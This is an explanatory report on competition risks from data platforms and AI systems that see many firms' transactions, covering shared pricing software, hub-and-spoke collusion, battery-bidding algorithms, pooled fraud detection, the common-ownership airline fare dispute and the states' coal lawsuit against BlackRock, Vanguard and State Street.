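# Risks from AI systems that can see across many companies' transactions

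## Why seeing many companies' dealings gives information and leverage

Companies routinely hand confidential records to outside systems that also serve their competitors. Landlords send rents and vacancies to pricing software, investment firms load their holdings into shared risk software, and shops put their sales through the same card networks. In Australia, for example, the large petrol chains for years sent the price at each of their stations to a data company, Informed Sources, every 15 or 30 minutes, and received the other chains' prices in return. Only subscribers had all the prices at once and up to date, while a driver could read the board at just one station at a time. In 2014 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took the company and five retailers to court, alleging that the service let the retailers communicate about prices and was likely to lessen competition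 in Melbourne. The case was settled in December 2015 without a court ruling on the claim, and the ACCC's *Petrol price information sharing proceedings resolved* sets out the terms.

Informed Sources held a vantage point, a position from which one system sees non-public dealings of many separate companies. The company or state body that runs such a system is its operator, and the companies whose dealings it sees are the observed firms. The position is valuable because it gives access to competitively sensitive information, meaning non-public facts, such as current prices, output plans or costs, that would help rivals predict or match a firm's moves.

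Who receives that information varies. The petrol chains saw one another's figures. In many newer services, only the operator sees clients' figures, and each client receives a recommended price. The economist Harrington (2026) argues in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel* that a client could not realistically infer its rivals' data from such a recommendation.

### Four harms

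An AI system that can see many companies' transactions can do harm in four ways. It can align rivals' prices, allow companies' own data to be used against them, make many companies act alike, and let its operator or a state cut companies off.

Price alignment is easiest to see in petrol retailing. The first chain to raise its price loses customers until the others follow. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Informed Sources and the Role of Platforms for Facilitating Anticompetitive Communication*, describe how a live feed of prices reduces that risk. A chain briefly posts the higher price at one quiet suburban station, rivals see this "flare" on the platform, and a rival can agree by posting the same price at one of its own stations. Their evidence comes from FuelCheck, a similar Australian platform, because the Informed Sources feed was not public. Three of the four economists had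 worked for the ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, on its case over Informed Sources, and the fourth had worked on the case for 7-Eleven, one of the retailers.

In separate work, Byrne bought station-level records from Informed Sources. Margins in Melbourne rose by about 30 per cent between 2007 and 2013, although the retailers never spoke to one another, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*. Australian petrol cartels in the 1990s had needed 40 to 45 phone calls to coordinate. Staff rather than algorithms set the Melbourne prices. The platform had been running since at least 2000, so retailers had its feed throughout the period, and the rise in margins doesn't show how they would have done without it.

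An operator that sells, lends or invests in the same markets as the firms it observes can also use their data against them. It can learn which of a client's products sell best, copy them and undercut the client, or trade ahead of a client's large order. The usual safeguard is a firewall, a technical or organisational barrier that keeps one client's data from other clients or from the operator's own trading, but clients can rarely inspect it.

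Correlated behaviour, where many firms act alike because they rely on the same system or model, can occur without bad intent. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, studied large batteries in Australia's electricity market, which buy power when it is cheap and sell it in the evening peak. Owners leave the bidding to software, and two systems, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software supplier he could identify. Batteries on the same software moved their bids together because the same program was using the same data, and they did so more after a July 2025 reform made public better data on how much energy the region's batteries held.

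That behaviour could have an innocent explanation, so Eschenbaum ran a stronger test. He took batteries that were holding back capacity, lowered the asking price for part of it, and recalculated the market to see who would have gained. In the evening peak, batteries passed up sales that would have paid their own owner but would have cost other owners whose batteries used the same software. He estimated how much weight the bids gave to those other owners' profits, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (counted like one's own), and the estimates were close to 1. Researchers who study common ownership, where the same investors hold shares in several competing companies, look for a similar weight with a different cause. The effect appeared only where one software supplier ran more than about 30 per cent of the battery capacity bidding near the market price, and it cost consumers an estimated $5.5 million a year.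 None of 500 comparison groups, made up of batteries on other software, explained the bids as well. These findings are inferred from bids, not from the software's code, so they don't show whether anyone intended the programs to behave this way.

The simplest way an operator can harm a firm is to cut it off. Harrington points out that a pricing-data company can threaten to withdraw its service from a client that ignores the recommended prices, much as a manufacturer can stop supplying a discounter. An operator can also refuse access to data. Writing about generative-AI companies in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) counts the ability to decide who may use data, and on what terms, as a source of market power separate from owning the data. Governments can also make use of an operator's position, a pattern that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman have traced in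 international networks. How much any of this harms a firm depends on whether it has an alternative to the operator.

### What pooled data is good for

The same breadth of view is also clearly useful for detecting fraud. Criminals split payments across banks so that no single bank sees the whole chain. BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, a joint experiment with the Bank of England, tested how much a payment system could help by analysing transactions across all the banks. The team built an artificial data set of 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions, hid 2,000 money-laundering schemes in it, and compared detection rates at the same number of flagged accounts. Banks working alone found 44 per cent of the illicit accounts. The payment system alone found 39 per cent, because it covered transactions across banks but had fewer details about each customer. When the banks also received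 the payment system's findings, they caught 12 per cent more illicit accounts. The improvement was 26 per cent for types of scheme that were new to the models. Because the data were artificial and experts designed the criminal patterns, the figures indicate potential rather than performance in use.

Seeing many companies' dealings also reveals risks that no single company can see. Suppose five banks each lend to one investment fund against the same shares. Each loan looks moderate to the bank that made it, but only someone who sees all five knows that a fall in those shares would force every bank to sell at once.

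Pooled data can also improve pricing. A specialist with many clients has more data and expertise than a single hotel or petrol chain, and it can spread the cost of a better pricing algorithm (software that sets or recommends prices from data) over all of them. Eschenbaum found such a gain among the batteries, whose bids tracked scarcity more closely after the 2025 reform. This directs stored power to the hours when it is most needed.

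The benefits and harms of a shared pricing service are hard to separate, so a service's usefulness doesn't show that it is harmless. A client that leaves could undercut the remaining clients, but it would also lose the service's skill at estimating demand. Harrington shows that the more valuable this skill is, the larger the markup the operator can build into its recommendations before clients leave.

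### Two firms and the temptation to cheat

A small example shows why visibility matters so much for prices. Two firms sell the same product at a cost of 10 per unit. Each chooses how much to produce, and the market price is 100 minus their total output. A firm acting for itself earns the most by subtracting its rival's output from 90 and producing half the result. When both do so, each produces 30. If they instead acted as one company and split the proceeds, which is called joint monopoly, they would produce less and charge more.

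| Outcome | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent competition | 30 | 40 | 900 |
| Joint monopoly | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 |
| One firm cheats on the monopoly outcome | 33.75 (cheat), 22.5 (rival) | 43.75 | about 1,139 (cheat), 759 (rival) |

The competitive price here is 40, which is above cost because there are only two sellers. Any higher price is supracompetitive. Both firms prefer 55 to 40, but each would earn even more by quietly raising its output while the other holds back. If they competed only once, both would cheat and the price would fall back to 40.

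Rivals that compete repeatedly can keep prices high by reacting to one another, without any agreement. In this tacit collusion, each firm avoids cutting its price because it expects the others to retaliate later. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, stress that this need not be collusion in the legal sense and may involve no communication.

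Whether the threat works depends on how much firms care about later profits. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight on next period's profit relative to this period's, and suppose a cheat goes undetected for k periods, after which both firms compete for good. Cheating brings 1,139 a period for k periods and 900 from then on; cooperation brings 1,012.5 throughout. Adding up each stream with its weights and multiplying both by (1 − δ), cooperation is at least as good when

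1,012.5 ≥ 1,139 × (1 − δ^k) + 900 × δ^k

which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (1,139 − 1,012.5) / (1,139 − 900) ≈ 0.53

For collusion to hold, the discount factor δ must be at least 0.53 if rivals detect cheating after one period, and at least 0.85 if they take four. Faster detection makes collusion easier to sustain because a cheating firm has less time to profit. Ivaldi and colleagues derive a condition of the same form for firms that compete directly on price, where the one-period threshold is exactly 0.5.

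Detection lags matter because firms discount the future for reasons besides interest, such as the risk that a new competitor will enter or the market will shrink. If δ reflected only interest at 10 per cent a year, lags would hardly matter, because a firm would have to escape notice for more than six years before cheating became profitable.

Ambiguity matters at least as much as delay. In the example, the cheated firm would see the price drop from 55 to 43.75 and know at once that its rival had cheated, unless a fall in demand could also explain the drop. Ivaldi and colleagues model a market where each firm sees only its own price and sales, and demand disappears in any period with probability μ. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand has disappeared or a rival has cut its price, so it must sometimes start a price war when no one has cheated. Even the threat of a permanent price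 war then sustains collusion only if δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − μ)). With μ at 0.3 the threshold is about 0.71, and with μ at one half or more collusion is impossible. With a live feed of rivals' prices, a firm can immediately tell a price cut from a fall in demand.

### The operator as hub

The firms in the example have only each other to watch. With an operator involved, they can coordinate through it instead. The OECD's *Hub-and-spoke arrangements* describes how competitors (the spokes) can coordinate through a common manufacturer, retailer or service provider (the hub) without direct contact with each other. Harrington regards a pricing-data company as an unusually capable hub. It can adjust a high price to every change in demand, and its monitoring is "likely to be near perfect" because clients keep sending it their actual prices. Such an arrangement is harder to prove under US law, since plaintiffs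 must show an agreement among the spokes, and the company is paid to discuss prices with clients. This is one difficulty in the litigation over RealPage's rent-setting software.

An operator may also gain from telling its clients less. Colluding firms are most tempted to undercut each other when demand is high, because one period's sales are then worth most. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) models an intermediary that sees demand when its clients do not. Its most profitable policy is to report the exact level of demand when it is low and to say only "high" above a cutoff, which reduces the temptation to undercut when demand is highest. Consumers are worse off at every level of demand than if the colluding firms could see it themselves. The result assumes that the intermediary maximises its clients' joint profit, which a real one may not do.

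Giving the firms themselves more visibility does not always raise prices. Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* shows that better information can undermine a cartel by helping members find more profitable ways to cheat. Real-world evidence comes from the petrol settlement, which took Coles Express, the largest of the five chains, off the Informed Sources platform while the other four stayed on. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) found that competition then softened. Unable to follow rivals closely, Coles changed its prices less often and set them higher, and the others raised theirs in response. Margins rose by 5.9 Australian cents a litre at Coles and 3.4 at its rivals, adding about A$33 million a year to the retailers' profits, according to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information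 sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026). Nobody tried cutting off all five chains, which might have had a different effect.

### What AI adds

Older software works on structured data such as prices, dates and station numbers. A language model can also read contracts, emails, support tickets and notes of phone calls, where companies record much of what they plan to do. An operator that could once see what its clients charged may now also be able to learn why they set those prices and what they plan to do next.

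AI can also infer facts that nobody disclosed. Hertha's models, which were machine-learning classifiers and not language models, identified suspect accounts from payment patterns without names or addresses. An operator might use similar methods to infer from a firm's orders and payments that the firm is short of cash or about to expand, though Hertha did not test this. Hertha also found that models trained on confirmed past cases did far better than models that looked for anomalies without them, so an operator that never learns whether its inferences were correct will make less accurate ones.

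A program that bids for several companies can also act faster than pricing staff at separate companies. Melbourne's pricing staff took about five years to settle into a stable pattern, including 18 months of disorder, as they tried to infer rivals' intentions from price changes alone. The Australian battery software bids in a market that clears every five minutes, and Eschenbaum found the protective behaviour concentrated in bids revised within the last 15 minutes. Because one program bids for several owners, no rival has to notice a price cut and respond to it. The owners could override the software, but he thinks they rarely do because the bidding is so complex and fast.

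## Common ownership and airline fares

Rival companies may share large shareholders as well as software suppliers. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar and Vives, 2025) shows that at the end of 2014 the asset manager BlackRock was among the three largest voting shareholders of each of the six biggest US airlines. An investor that owns part of both Delta and United gains when both charge more, but gains little when one cuts fares and takes passengers from the other. According to the common ownership hypothesis, managers take this interest into account and compete less hard. The hypothesis involves no AI or exchange of secrets. Some of the first evidence for it came from airline fares, and economists still disagree about whether that evidence holds.

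### The weight on a rival's profit

Economists express the hypothesis as a weight, λ (lambda), that a firm's managers put on a rival's profit. With λ at 0.5, the managers value a dollar earned by the rival as much as 50 cents earned by their own firm.

In the earlier two-firm example (cost 10, price 100 minus total output), a firm with output q₁, facing a rival with output q₂, now chooses q₁ to maximise

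(90 − q₁ − q₂) × (q₁ + λq₂)

The first bracket is the profit per unit. The second is the firm's own units plus λ times the rival's. The firm's best choice of q₁ satisfies 90 − 2q₁ − (1 + λ)q₂ = 0, and when both firms are alike, each produces 90/(3 + λ).

| λ | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 | 900 |
| 0.1 | 29.0 | 41.9 | 927 |
| 0.5 | 25.7 | 48.6 | 992 |
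| 1 | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 |

When λ = 1, managers value the rival's profit as much as their own firm's, so the firms charge the monopoly price. Unlike a cartel, they don't need monitoring or threats of retaliation to sustain that price, because the managers have no incentive to cheat.

The size of λ depends on who owns the shares. The usual formula is

λ = Σ(γ × β_rival) / Σ(γ × β_own)

where each sum runs over all the firm's shareholders, γ is a shareholder's control over the firm, β_own is its stake in the firm and β_rival is its stake in the rival. Suppose a fund owns 10 per cent of each of two companies. Each company also has a founder who owns 10 per cent of it and nothing of the other, and savers with tiny stakes hold the rest. If control is proportional to shares, λ is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01), or 0.5. Now both founders sell out to small savers. The founder's term drops out of the denominator,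 λ rises to 1, and the predicted price goes from 48.6 to 55, although the fund has not bought a single share. On paper, a tenth of the stock now gives it all the influence.

Much therefore depends on how one measures control. Azar and Vives use the Banzhaf index, which counts how often a shareholder's vote would decide an election. It gives an investor with 51 per cent of the votes full control and everyone else none. BlackRock had 4.1 per cent of Delta's votes but 7.7 per cent of control under this index, because ownership of the other shares was so dispersed.

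Azar and Vives use these figures to calculate that in late 2014 United's shareholders would have wanted it to value a dollar of American's profit at 53 cents and a dollar of Frontier's at 10 cents. The average weight an airline would have put on other airlines' profits ranged from 0.05 for Allegiant to 0.73 for Delta. In three of the 90 pairs the weight was above 1, so American, for instance, should have preferred a dollar of profit at United to a dollar of its own. It is hard to believe that American's managers behaved like that. The formula gives the weights that shareholders' portfolios imply, but only data on prices or conduct can show whether managers act on them.

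### Measuring concentration when owners overlap

Competition authorities commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally between two firms scores 50² + 50² = 5,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

The modified index, or MHHI, is the HHI plus a term for shared ownership called the MHHI delta. The delta is calculated by multiplying each firm's share by each rival's share and by the weight, λ, that the firm puts on that rival, then adding up the results. For two equal firms with λ = 0.5, the delta is 50 × 50 × 0.5, counted once for each firm, which adds 2,500 points to an HHI of 5,000. With λ = 1, the MHHI reaches 10,000, the same as a monopoly. In Azar and Vives's data, the average US airline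 route between 2001 and 2019 had an HHI of about 4,700 and a delta of about 2,200, fairly close to the example with λ = 0.5.

### The 2018 airline study

José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu circulated *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* in 2014 and published it in the *Journal of Finance* in 2018. They used US ticket data for 2001 to 2014, calculated the MHHI delta for each route and quarter, and compared changes in the delta with changes in fares on the same route. Because they compared each route with itself over time, lasting differences between routes, such as distance, could not explain a link between the delta and fares.

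Researchers estimated that airline fares were 3 to 7 per cent higher under common ownership than they would have been under separate ownership. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation cites this figure in *Common Ownership and Prices* (2025), a hostile review of the research. Individuals, foundations and corporations finance the Committee, and its members include Vanguard's head of regulatory policy and a co-founder of BlackRock.

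A second test used BlackRock's takeover of another large asset manager, Barclays Global Investors. The deal combined two portfolios of airline shares, which raised common ownership substantially on some routes and hardly at all on others. Tecu (2021), in *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years*, reports that fares rose more on routes where the combined portfolios implied more overlap, and that similar routes without the extra overlap had no such increase. This is better evidence than the general correlation because fares on particular routes are unlikely to have motivated the takeover.

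If shared shareholders raised fares by 3 to 7 per cent, the effect would be very large, about the same as that of a merger between direct competitors. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed 40 studies of airline mergers in *Airline Competition* (2026). The three strongest studies of fares found increases of 1 to 8 per cent on routes that both merging airlines had flown. The comparison is rough, because a merger can also cut costs and hold fares down. The review covers mergers, so it does not settle the argument over shareholders.

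Any study of common ownership in these years has to separate its effects from those of multimarket contact, which mergers increase. Airlines have multimarket contact when they compete with each other on many routes, so each can answer a fare cut on one route with a fare cut on another. All seven studies in GAO's review that examined the effects of this contact found that more of it led to higher fares or worse service.

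The general trend in fares also cannot show whether common ownership raises them. GAO found that fares, adjusted for inflation and including bag and change fees, were on average 15 per cent lower in 2024 than in 2007. Common ownership grew over much of that period. But ultra-low-cost airlines also expanded, from 4 per cent of passengers in 2007 to 13 per cent in 2022, and their competition could have hidden a smaller increase in fares caused by common ownership.

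### The challenge to the result

The main objection to the 2018 study is that the MHHI delta depends on market shares, which are themselves a result of competition. If two airlines each carry half the passengers on a route and λ is 0.5, the delta is 2,500. If one of them then cuts its fares until it carries 80 per cent of the passengers, the delta falls to 1,600 (80 × 20 × 0.5, counted twice). A researcher who looked only at the delta and fares would see lower common ownership going with lower fares, although the airlines' owners have not changed.

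Azar, Schmalz and Tecu controlled for the ordinary HHI. This control would remove the problem if every pair of airlines had the same λ, because the delta would then be an exact function of the HHI. But λ differs from pair to pair, so the control can remove only part of the problem.

Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone tested how much this matters in their 2022 paper, *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. They rebuilt the delta twice, once with the airlines' true market shares and placebo (stand-in) ownership data, and once with true ownership and placebo market shares. In *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, they report that the version with placebo ownership still had a large, significant correlation with fares, while the version with placebo market shares had none.

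Replacing real market shares with stand-ins makes the delta a less accurate description of each route, which alone could hide a real effect. The other result is much harder to dismiss, because if a measure built on the wrong owners also predicts fares, the original correlation is weak evidence that the owners matter.

Dennis and colleagues also questioned how the 2018 study measured control. It counted only shares that investors had reported as voting shares, and investors report this inconsistently. When they allowed for other kinds of influence, such as the threat to sell, which any shareholder can make, the link between common ownership and fares was no longer significant. Azar and Vives's list of large voting shareholders gives some support to this criticism. Vanguard, one of the world's largest asset managers, is not among the top ten at any of the six airlines.

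Tecu replied that treating every non-voting share as a voting share overwrites the reported data with no reason to expect the new data to be better. She added that failing to find an effect does not prove there is none. That is fair, but it does not refute the placebo result.

Researchers also disagree about how to treat bankrupt airlines. At least one major airline was operating in bankruptcy in half of the quarters from 2001 to 2014, and the 2018 study assumed that shareholders kept their control and their claim on profits throughout. Dennis and colleagues found a much weaker correlation when they assumed that shareholders of a bankrupt airline lost either one. Tecu replied that setting control to zero creates large artificial jumps in the ownership measure. She and her co-authors had instead dropped the bankrupt periods, and the effect became stronger. But the Committee on Capital Markets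 Regulation says the effect disappears when those periods are dropped, citing a BlackRock document and one of the Committee's own letters.

Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, who wrote the 2018 study, published a longer reply in 2022 using a measure of common ownership that does not move with market shares. They wrote that they "do not claim a causal interpretation of their panel regression estimates". That statement covers only the general correlation between the delta and fares, and Tecu had based the causal argument largely on the BlackRock takeover. The Committee therefore reads the statement too broadly when it treats it as a concession that nothing shows common ownership raises fares.

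### Investors who own the whole economy

Azar returned to the question with Xavier Vives in a 2025 paper that considers what airline investors own in other industries. Index funds own shares in almost every listed company, so a fund that holds all the airlines also holds hotels, banks and retailers. Lower fares leave travellers with more money to spend on other things and reduce costs for companies that buy tickets, so such a fund might prefer them. Barbara Novick, the BlackRock co-founder who sits on the Committee, had made this argument in 2019, writing that index funds "own the whole market and do not benefit from lessened competition".

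Azar and Vives put the argument into a model with two weights, one on the profits of rivals within the industry and one on the profits of firms outside it. For an industry that is a small part of the economy, a firm's markup, as a share of its price, is approximately

(1/θ) × [s + (1 − s) × λ_within − λ_outside]

where s is the firm's market share and θ measures how readily consumers shift spending between industries. With two equal firms and θ = 3, a value that they use in simulations, the markup is 17 per cent when no owners overlap. It rises to 25 per cent if λ_within is 0.5, and falls to 8 per cent if both weights are 0.5. Ownership spread evenly across the economy would make prices lower than if each firm had separate owners.

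Both weights come from the same formula and assume that managers serve their shareholders' whole portfolios. A reader who doubts that an airline's managers would give up profit to benefit a retailer, and so rejects one weight, should also be wary of the other.

To test the model, Azar and Vives extended the airline data to 2019, giving them about 1.5 million observations, each recording an airline's average fare on one route in one quarter. To address the market-share problem, they used a version of each weight that ignores market shares to predict the version that includes them, then relied only on the predicted part. Greater overlap within the industry was associated with higher fares, while greater overlap with other industries was associated with lower fares. Excluding periods when major airlines were bankrupt made little difference. Changes in ownership also came before the changes in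 fares, as one would expect if ownership were the cause.

At the average weights, the main estimates imply that overlap within the industry raises fares by about 6.5 per cent and overlap outside it lowers them by 5 per cent, a net increase of 1.6 per cent. A second analysis used only changes in ownership that came from mergers between financial institutions, a broader version of the BlackRock test. Both effects became much larger and less precise, and the same arithmetic gives a net decrease of about 7 per cent, or 2 per cent without the mergers of 2008 and 2009. Both methods support separating the two kinds of ownership, but the first implies that common ownership as a whole raises fares and the second that it lowers them.

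Azar and Vives describe the overall association with fares as negative for the Big Three (the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street) and positive for other shareholders, but their figures for the Big Three are less clear. At average weights, the effect within the industry is about +10 per cent and the effect outside it about −9 per cent, which leaves roughly +1 per cent, though a large fraction of the individual observations are below zero. According to the Committee's review, a later paper by Azar and Ricardo Ribeiro (2024), which excluded airline bankruptcies, did find that the largest asset managers lowered fares on balance. The evidence therefore gives little support to the original fear that these three investors raise fares. The evidence is less favourable to investors who hold large stakes in several airlines and little else.

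The effect of outside holdings may also arise because the same investors own airlines' suppliers and business customers. Closer cooperation between those firms could reduce fares without any manager thinking about the wider economy. Azar and Vives tried to separate the two explanations by giving more weight to industries that buy a lot of air travel. The new measure had a correlation of more than 98 per cent with the old one, so they could not distinguish between the explanations.

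### Other industries and the whole economy

Studies of single industries disagree just as much. In the Committee's summary, Torshizi and Clapp (2021) attributed 6 to 14 per cent of the increase in maize, cotton and soybean seed prices over twenty years to common ownership, while Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) found no effect on the price of breakfast cereal. Azar, Raina and Schmalz (2022) linked common ownership of US banks to higher account fees and lower interest for savers. Gramlich and Grundl (2024) used a measure of common ownership that left out market shares and found no conclusive link.

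Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estañol (2022) found that a maker of generic drugs is less likely to enter a market against a brand-name company with the same owners, as did Xie and Gerakos (2020). Studying entry has the advantage that the result doesn't depend on a concentration index, because a company either launches a product or does not. The Committee objects that these are correlations and that the first study's data include the 2008 financial crisis, which distorted results elsewhere in this literature.

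The Committee's own study covers 52 industries from 2000 to 2023 and compares quarterly changes in producer prices with changes in the MHHI delta. No industry had a significant positive link at the usual 95 per cent level. One did at the looser 90 per cent level, but the report identifies it as engineering and accounting services in the text and as railways in the table. Leaving market shares out of the delta gave much the same result.

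The Committee's conclusion that the study "firmly disproves" a general effect is too strong. The study's industry categories are very broad. "Chemicals and allied products" groups medicines with paint and fertiliser, whose makers do not compete, and "transportation by air" has a single national price, whereas the airline studies compare thousands of routes. Each industry also has fewer than a hundred quarterly observations, so the study could easily miss an effect confined to close rivals. The study does make a large effect across all industries unlikely. Koch, Panayides and Thomas (2021) tried five measures of common ownership across 78 industries and also found no significant link with prices.

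In *A Tale of Two Networks*, Ederer and Pellegrino (2025) ask how much harm common ownership would do across the US economy if the hypothesis were true. They measure deadweight loss, the value that nobody receives because some buyers no longer buy at the higher price. In the two-firm example, when the price rises from 40 to 48.6, the firms together gain 184 and buyers lose 478. The deadweight loss is the difference of 294, or 8 per cent of the 3,600 in total surplus that buyers and firms shared before the price rose.

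They made the same kind of calculation for US listed companies from 1995 to 2021, using the wording of company descriptions to judge which firms sell similar products. In their main version, the loss grew from 1.4 per cent of total surplus in 1995 to 13.2 per cent in 2021. That year, common ownership added $1.1 trillion to profits and cost consumers $2.4 trillion.

The estimated loss depends heavily on how much influence shareholders have. If only investors with at least 5 per cent of a company can affect its decisions, the loss in 2021 is 9.2 per cent. If managers are well protected from their shareholders, it is about 3.5 per cent. All these figures assume that firms act to some degree on their owners' wider interests, so they cannot help to resolve the dispute over fares. They do show why the dispute matters, since even the lowest figure is a large loss.

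### Do owners carry information between rivals?

The hypothesis does not require an investor to tell one airline about another. Large investors disclose their shareholdings in regulatory filings, so managers can see who owns their rivals. Shareholders may not need to do anything at all. Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz (2023) found that executives' wealth depended less on their own company's performance where common ownership was greater, which gives executives less reason to compete for customers. That finding is also disputed. According to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, Kwon (2017) measured changes in pay in per cent instead of dollars and got the opposite result.

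Investors do talk to companies, however, and an asset manager that meets privately with managers of several competing airlines can compare what they say. Tecu describes such meetings as commonplace and says that some are held specifically to discuss competitive strategy. Critics reply that companies are unlikely to reveal detailed plans there, and that competition law deters investors from openly encouraging collusion. Tecu thinks such detail is unnecessary because general reminders about "discipline" may be enough.

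Her answer is more about influence than information. An investor that urges Delta to add fewer seats is stating a preference, whereas telling Delta that United was about to add fewer seats would pass on competitively sensitive information. The request can still convey some information about rivals, because an airline that hears it may guess that they have heard it too.

In the best-known example, some shareholders used public earnings calls, where companies discuss their results with investors, to press airlines for "capacity discipline", or restraint in adding seats. The US Department of Justice investigated, and consumers brought class actions. GAO lists capacity restraint among several reasons fares rose between 2007 and 2012, along with weaker competition from low-cost airlines. But rivals can follow earnings calls themselves, so they don't need a shared owner to relay the message.

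Shared directors are another possible route. US law usually prohibits one person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies, yet Tecu cites research that found such overlaps surprisingly common among companies in the same industry. Some of those companies may not compete, and a count of shared directors does not measure what they pass on. The link to common ownership is also uncertain because, as the Committee points out, index fund managers generally do not take board seats or nominate directors, so someone else would usually have chosen any shared director.

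None of the studies described here tests whether AI or any other software acts as a channel between companies with the same owners. Their ownership data come from regulatory filings, which record how many shares an investor held but not what its staff or systems learned from one company and used in dealing with another. Internal records of meetings might show this, and lawsuits such as the states' coal case against the Big Three are one way to obtain them.

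## The coal lawsuit against BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street

On 27 November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in a federal court in Texas, and two more states joined later. The states accuse the three asset managers of using their shares in competing coal companies to make those companies mine less. The complaint describes particular votes, pledges and demands, whereas the airline studies had to infer shareholders' influence from fares. The complaint is about the conduct of people at the three firms, not AI.

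The complaint, reproduced in *Texas et al. v. BlackRock, Inc. et al* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024), opens by claiming that coal producers had spent four years obeying "the commands of Larry Fink", BlackRock's chief executive, and of his fellow asset managers instead of responding to prices. The case covers eight publicly traded producers, according to *Texas reaches $30M settlement in coal suit against Vanguard* (Farah, 2026).

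Much of the alleged conduct was public. The states point to climate initiatives that the firms joined, such as the Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative, whose members pledged to support net-zero emissions by 2050, and Climate Action 100+, whose members press large emitters to cut emissions. The firms also voted against directors at coal companies that they thought disclosed too little about climate risk. The states allege that the firms pressed producers to disclose how much coal they planned to mine, and that output fell and prices rose in certain coal markets between 2019 and 2022. The states asked for damages, fines and an order that could make the firms sell their coal shares.

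A separate set of claims, against BlackRock alone, rests on consumer protection law and doesn't depend on any harm to competition. The states say BlackRock told investors that some of its funds would pursue only financial returns, then used the shares those funds held to advance its climate goals.

### Two antitrust claims and an exemption

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which US authorities use to challenge mergers, prohibits buying shares when doing so may substantially lessen competition. It applies to small stakes as well as takeovers and to how an owner uses shares after buying them, and an investor acting alone can violate it.

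Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. To win under Section 1, the states must show that the three firms agreed with one another to pressure the coal companies. This claim fails if each firm independently came to the same view and acted on it, even if coal output fell as a result.

Section 7 exempts passive investors, meaning those who buy shares solely as an investment and do not use them, by voting or otherwise, to reduce competition substantially or to try to. An index fund easily meets the first condition because it buys every company in its index rather than choosing coal producers in particular. The second depends on what the fund's managers do with the shares, and the states say that these managers used them to cut output.

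The three firms asked the court in March 2025 to dismiss the case. At that stage, a US judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they plausibly describe a violation of the law. The exemption would not cover fund managers who used their votes to reduce output across an industry, so the firms could not rely on it without disputing the alleged facts.

In May 2025 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, backed the states in a statement of interest, a filing that gives the government's view in someone else's lawsuit. It was their first formal statement in a federal court about common shareholdings. They argued that the exemption protects most index investing and most efforts to improve how companies are run, but not using shares in competitors to encourage cuts in output across a market.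 The FTC added that public, industry-wide initiatives can break antitrust law even when they have a social purpose.

Both agencies also presented the filing as support for President Trump's energy policy, and the FTC's chairman attacked "climate change scaremongering". This is reason to doubt they would have been as keen to intervene in a similar case about another industry. Their reading of the exemption is narrower than their rhetoric and would not affect an ordinary index fund.

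### What the judge decided in August 2025

On 1 August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle let both federal antitrust claims go ahead. On section 7, he cited "dozens of specific examples" of the firms' conduct, including their public commitments and their votes against directors, according to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc.* He found that the firms did not qualify for the exemption at this stage, but they can raise it again once there is evidence.

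The Sherman Act claim was harder for the states, who had no document or witness describing an agreement. US courts allow plaintiffs to argue from parallel conduct (rivals doing similar things at similar times) if other facts suggest that the rivals were not acting independently. Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) lists the parallel conduct that the judge relied on: the firms joined climate initiatives, made similar public commitments, met coal companies' managers and voted alike on disclosure. The judge counted the firms' "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" among the additional facts.

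That last point could support either side, because three firms with the same conviction have a reason to work together but also a reason to act alike without any agreement. Membership of the same initiative is somewhat better evidence of an agreement, since it gives the firms a place to coordinate, but a general pledge on emissions is not the same as a plan to restrict coal.

Kernodle acknowledged these weaknesses. He wrote, in a passage that ESG Today quotes, that the states' claims "lack direct evidence of a conspiracy", and he called the circumstantial evidence "a close call". He also warned that the states might be unable to prove either that the firms had used their shares to reduce output or that an agreement between them had harmed competition. The ruling therefore establishes that the states' theory is legally possible, but contains no finding that the firms did what the states allege.

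The judge dismissed the state antitrust claims that paralleled the federal ones, along with two of the consumer claims. The other consumer claims against BlackRock continue under the laws of Texas, Montana, Iowa and Nebraska.

### The case for the asset managers

BlackRock calls the lawsuit's claim an "absurd theory that coal companies conspired with their shareholders to reduce coal production". One good reason to doubt the theory is that index funds own the whole market, including the power companies that buy coal and the manufacturers that buy their electricity. In the earlier two-firm example, moving from competition to joint monopoly raises the firms' combined profit by 225 and costs their customers 787.5, so an investor with equal stakes in the firms and all their customers would lose $3.50 for every dollar it gained.

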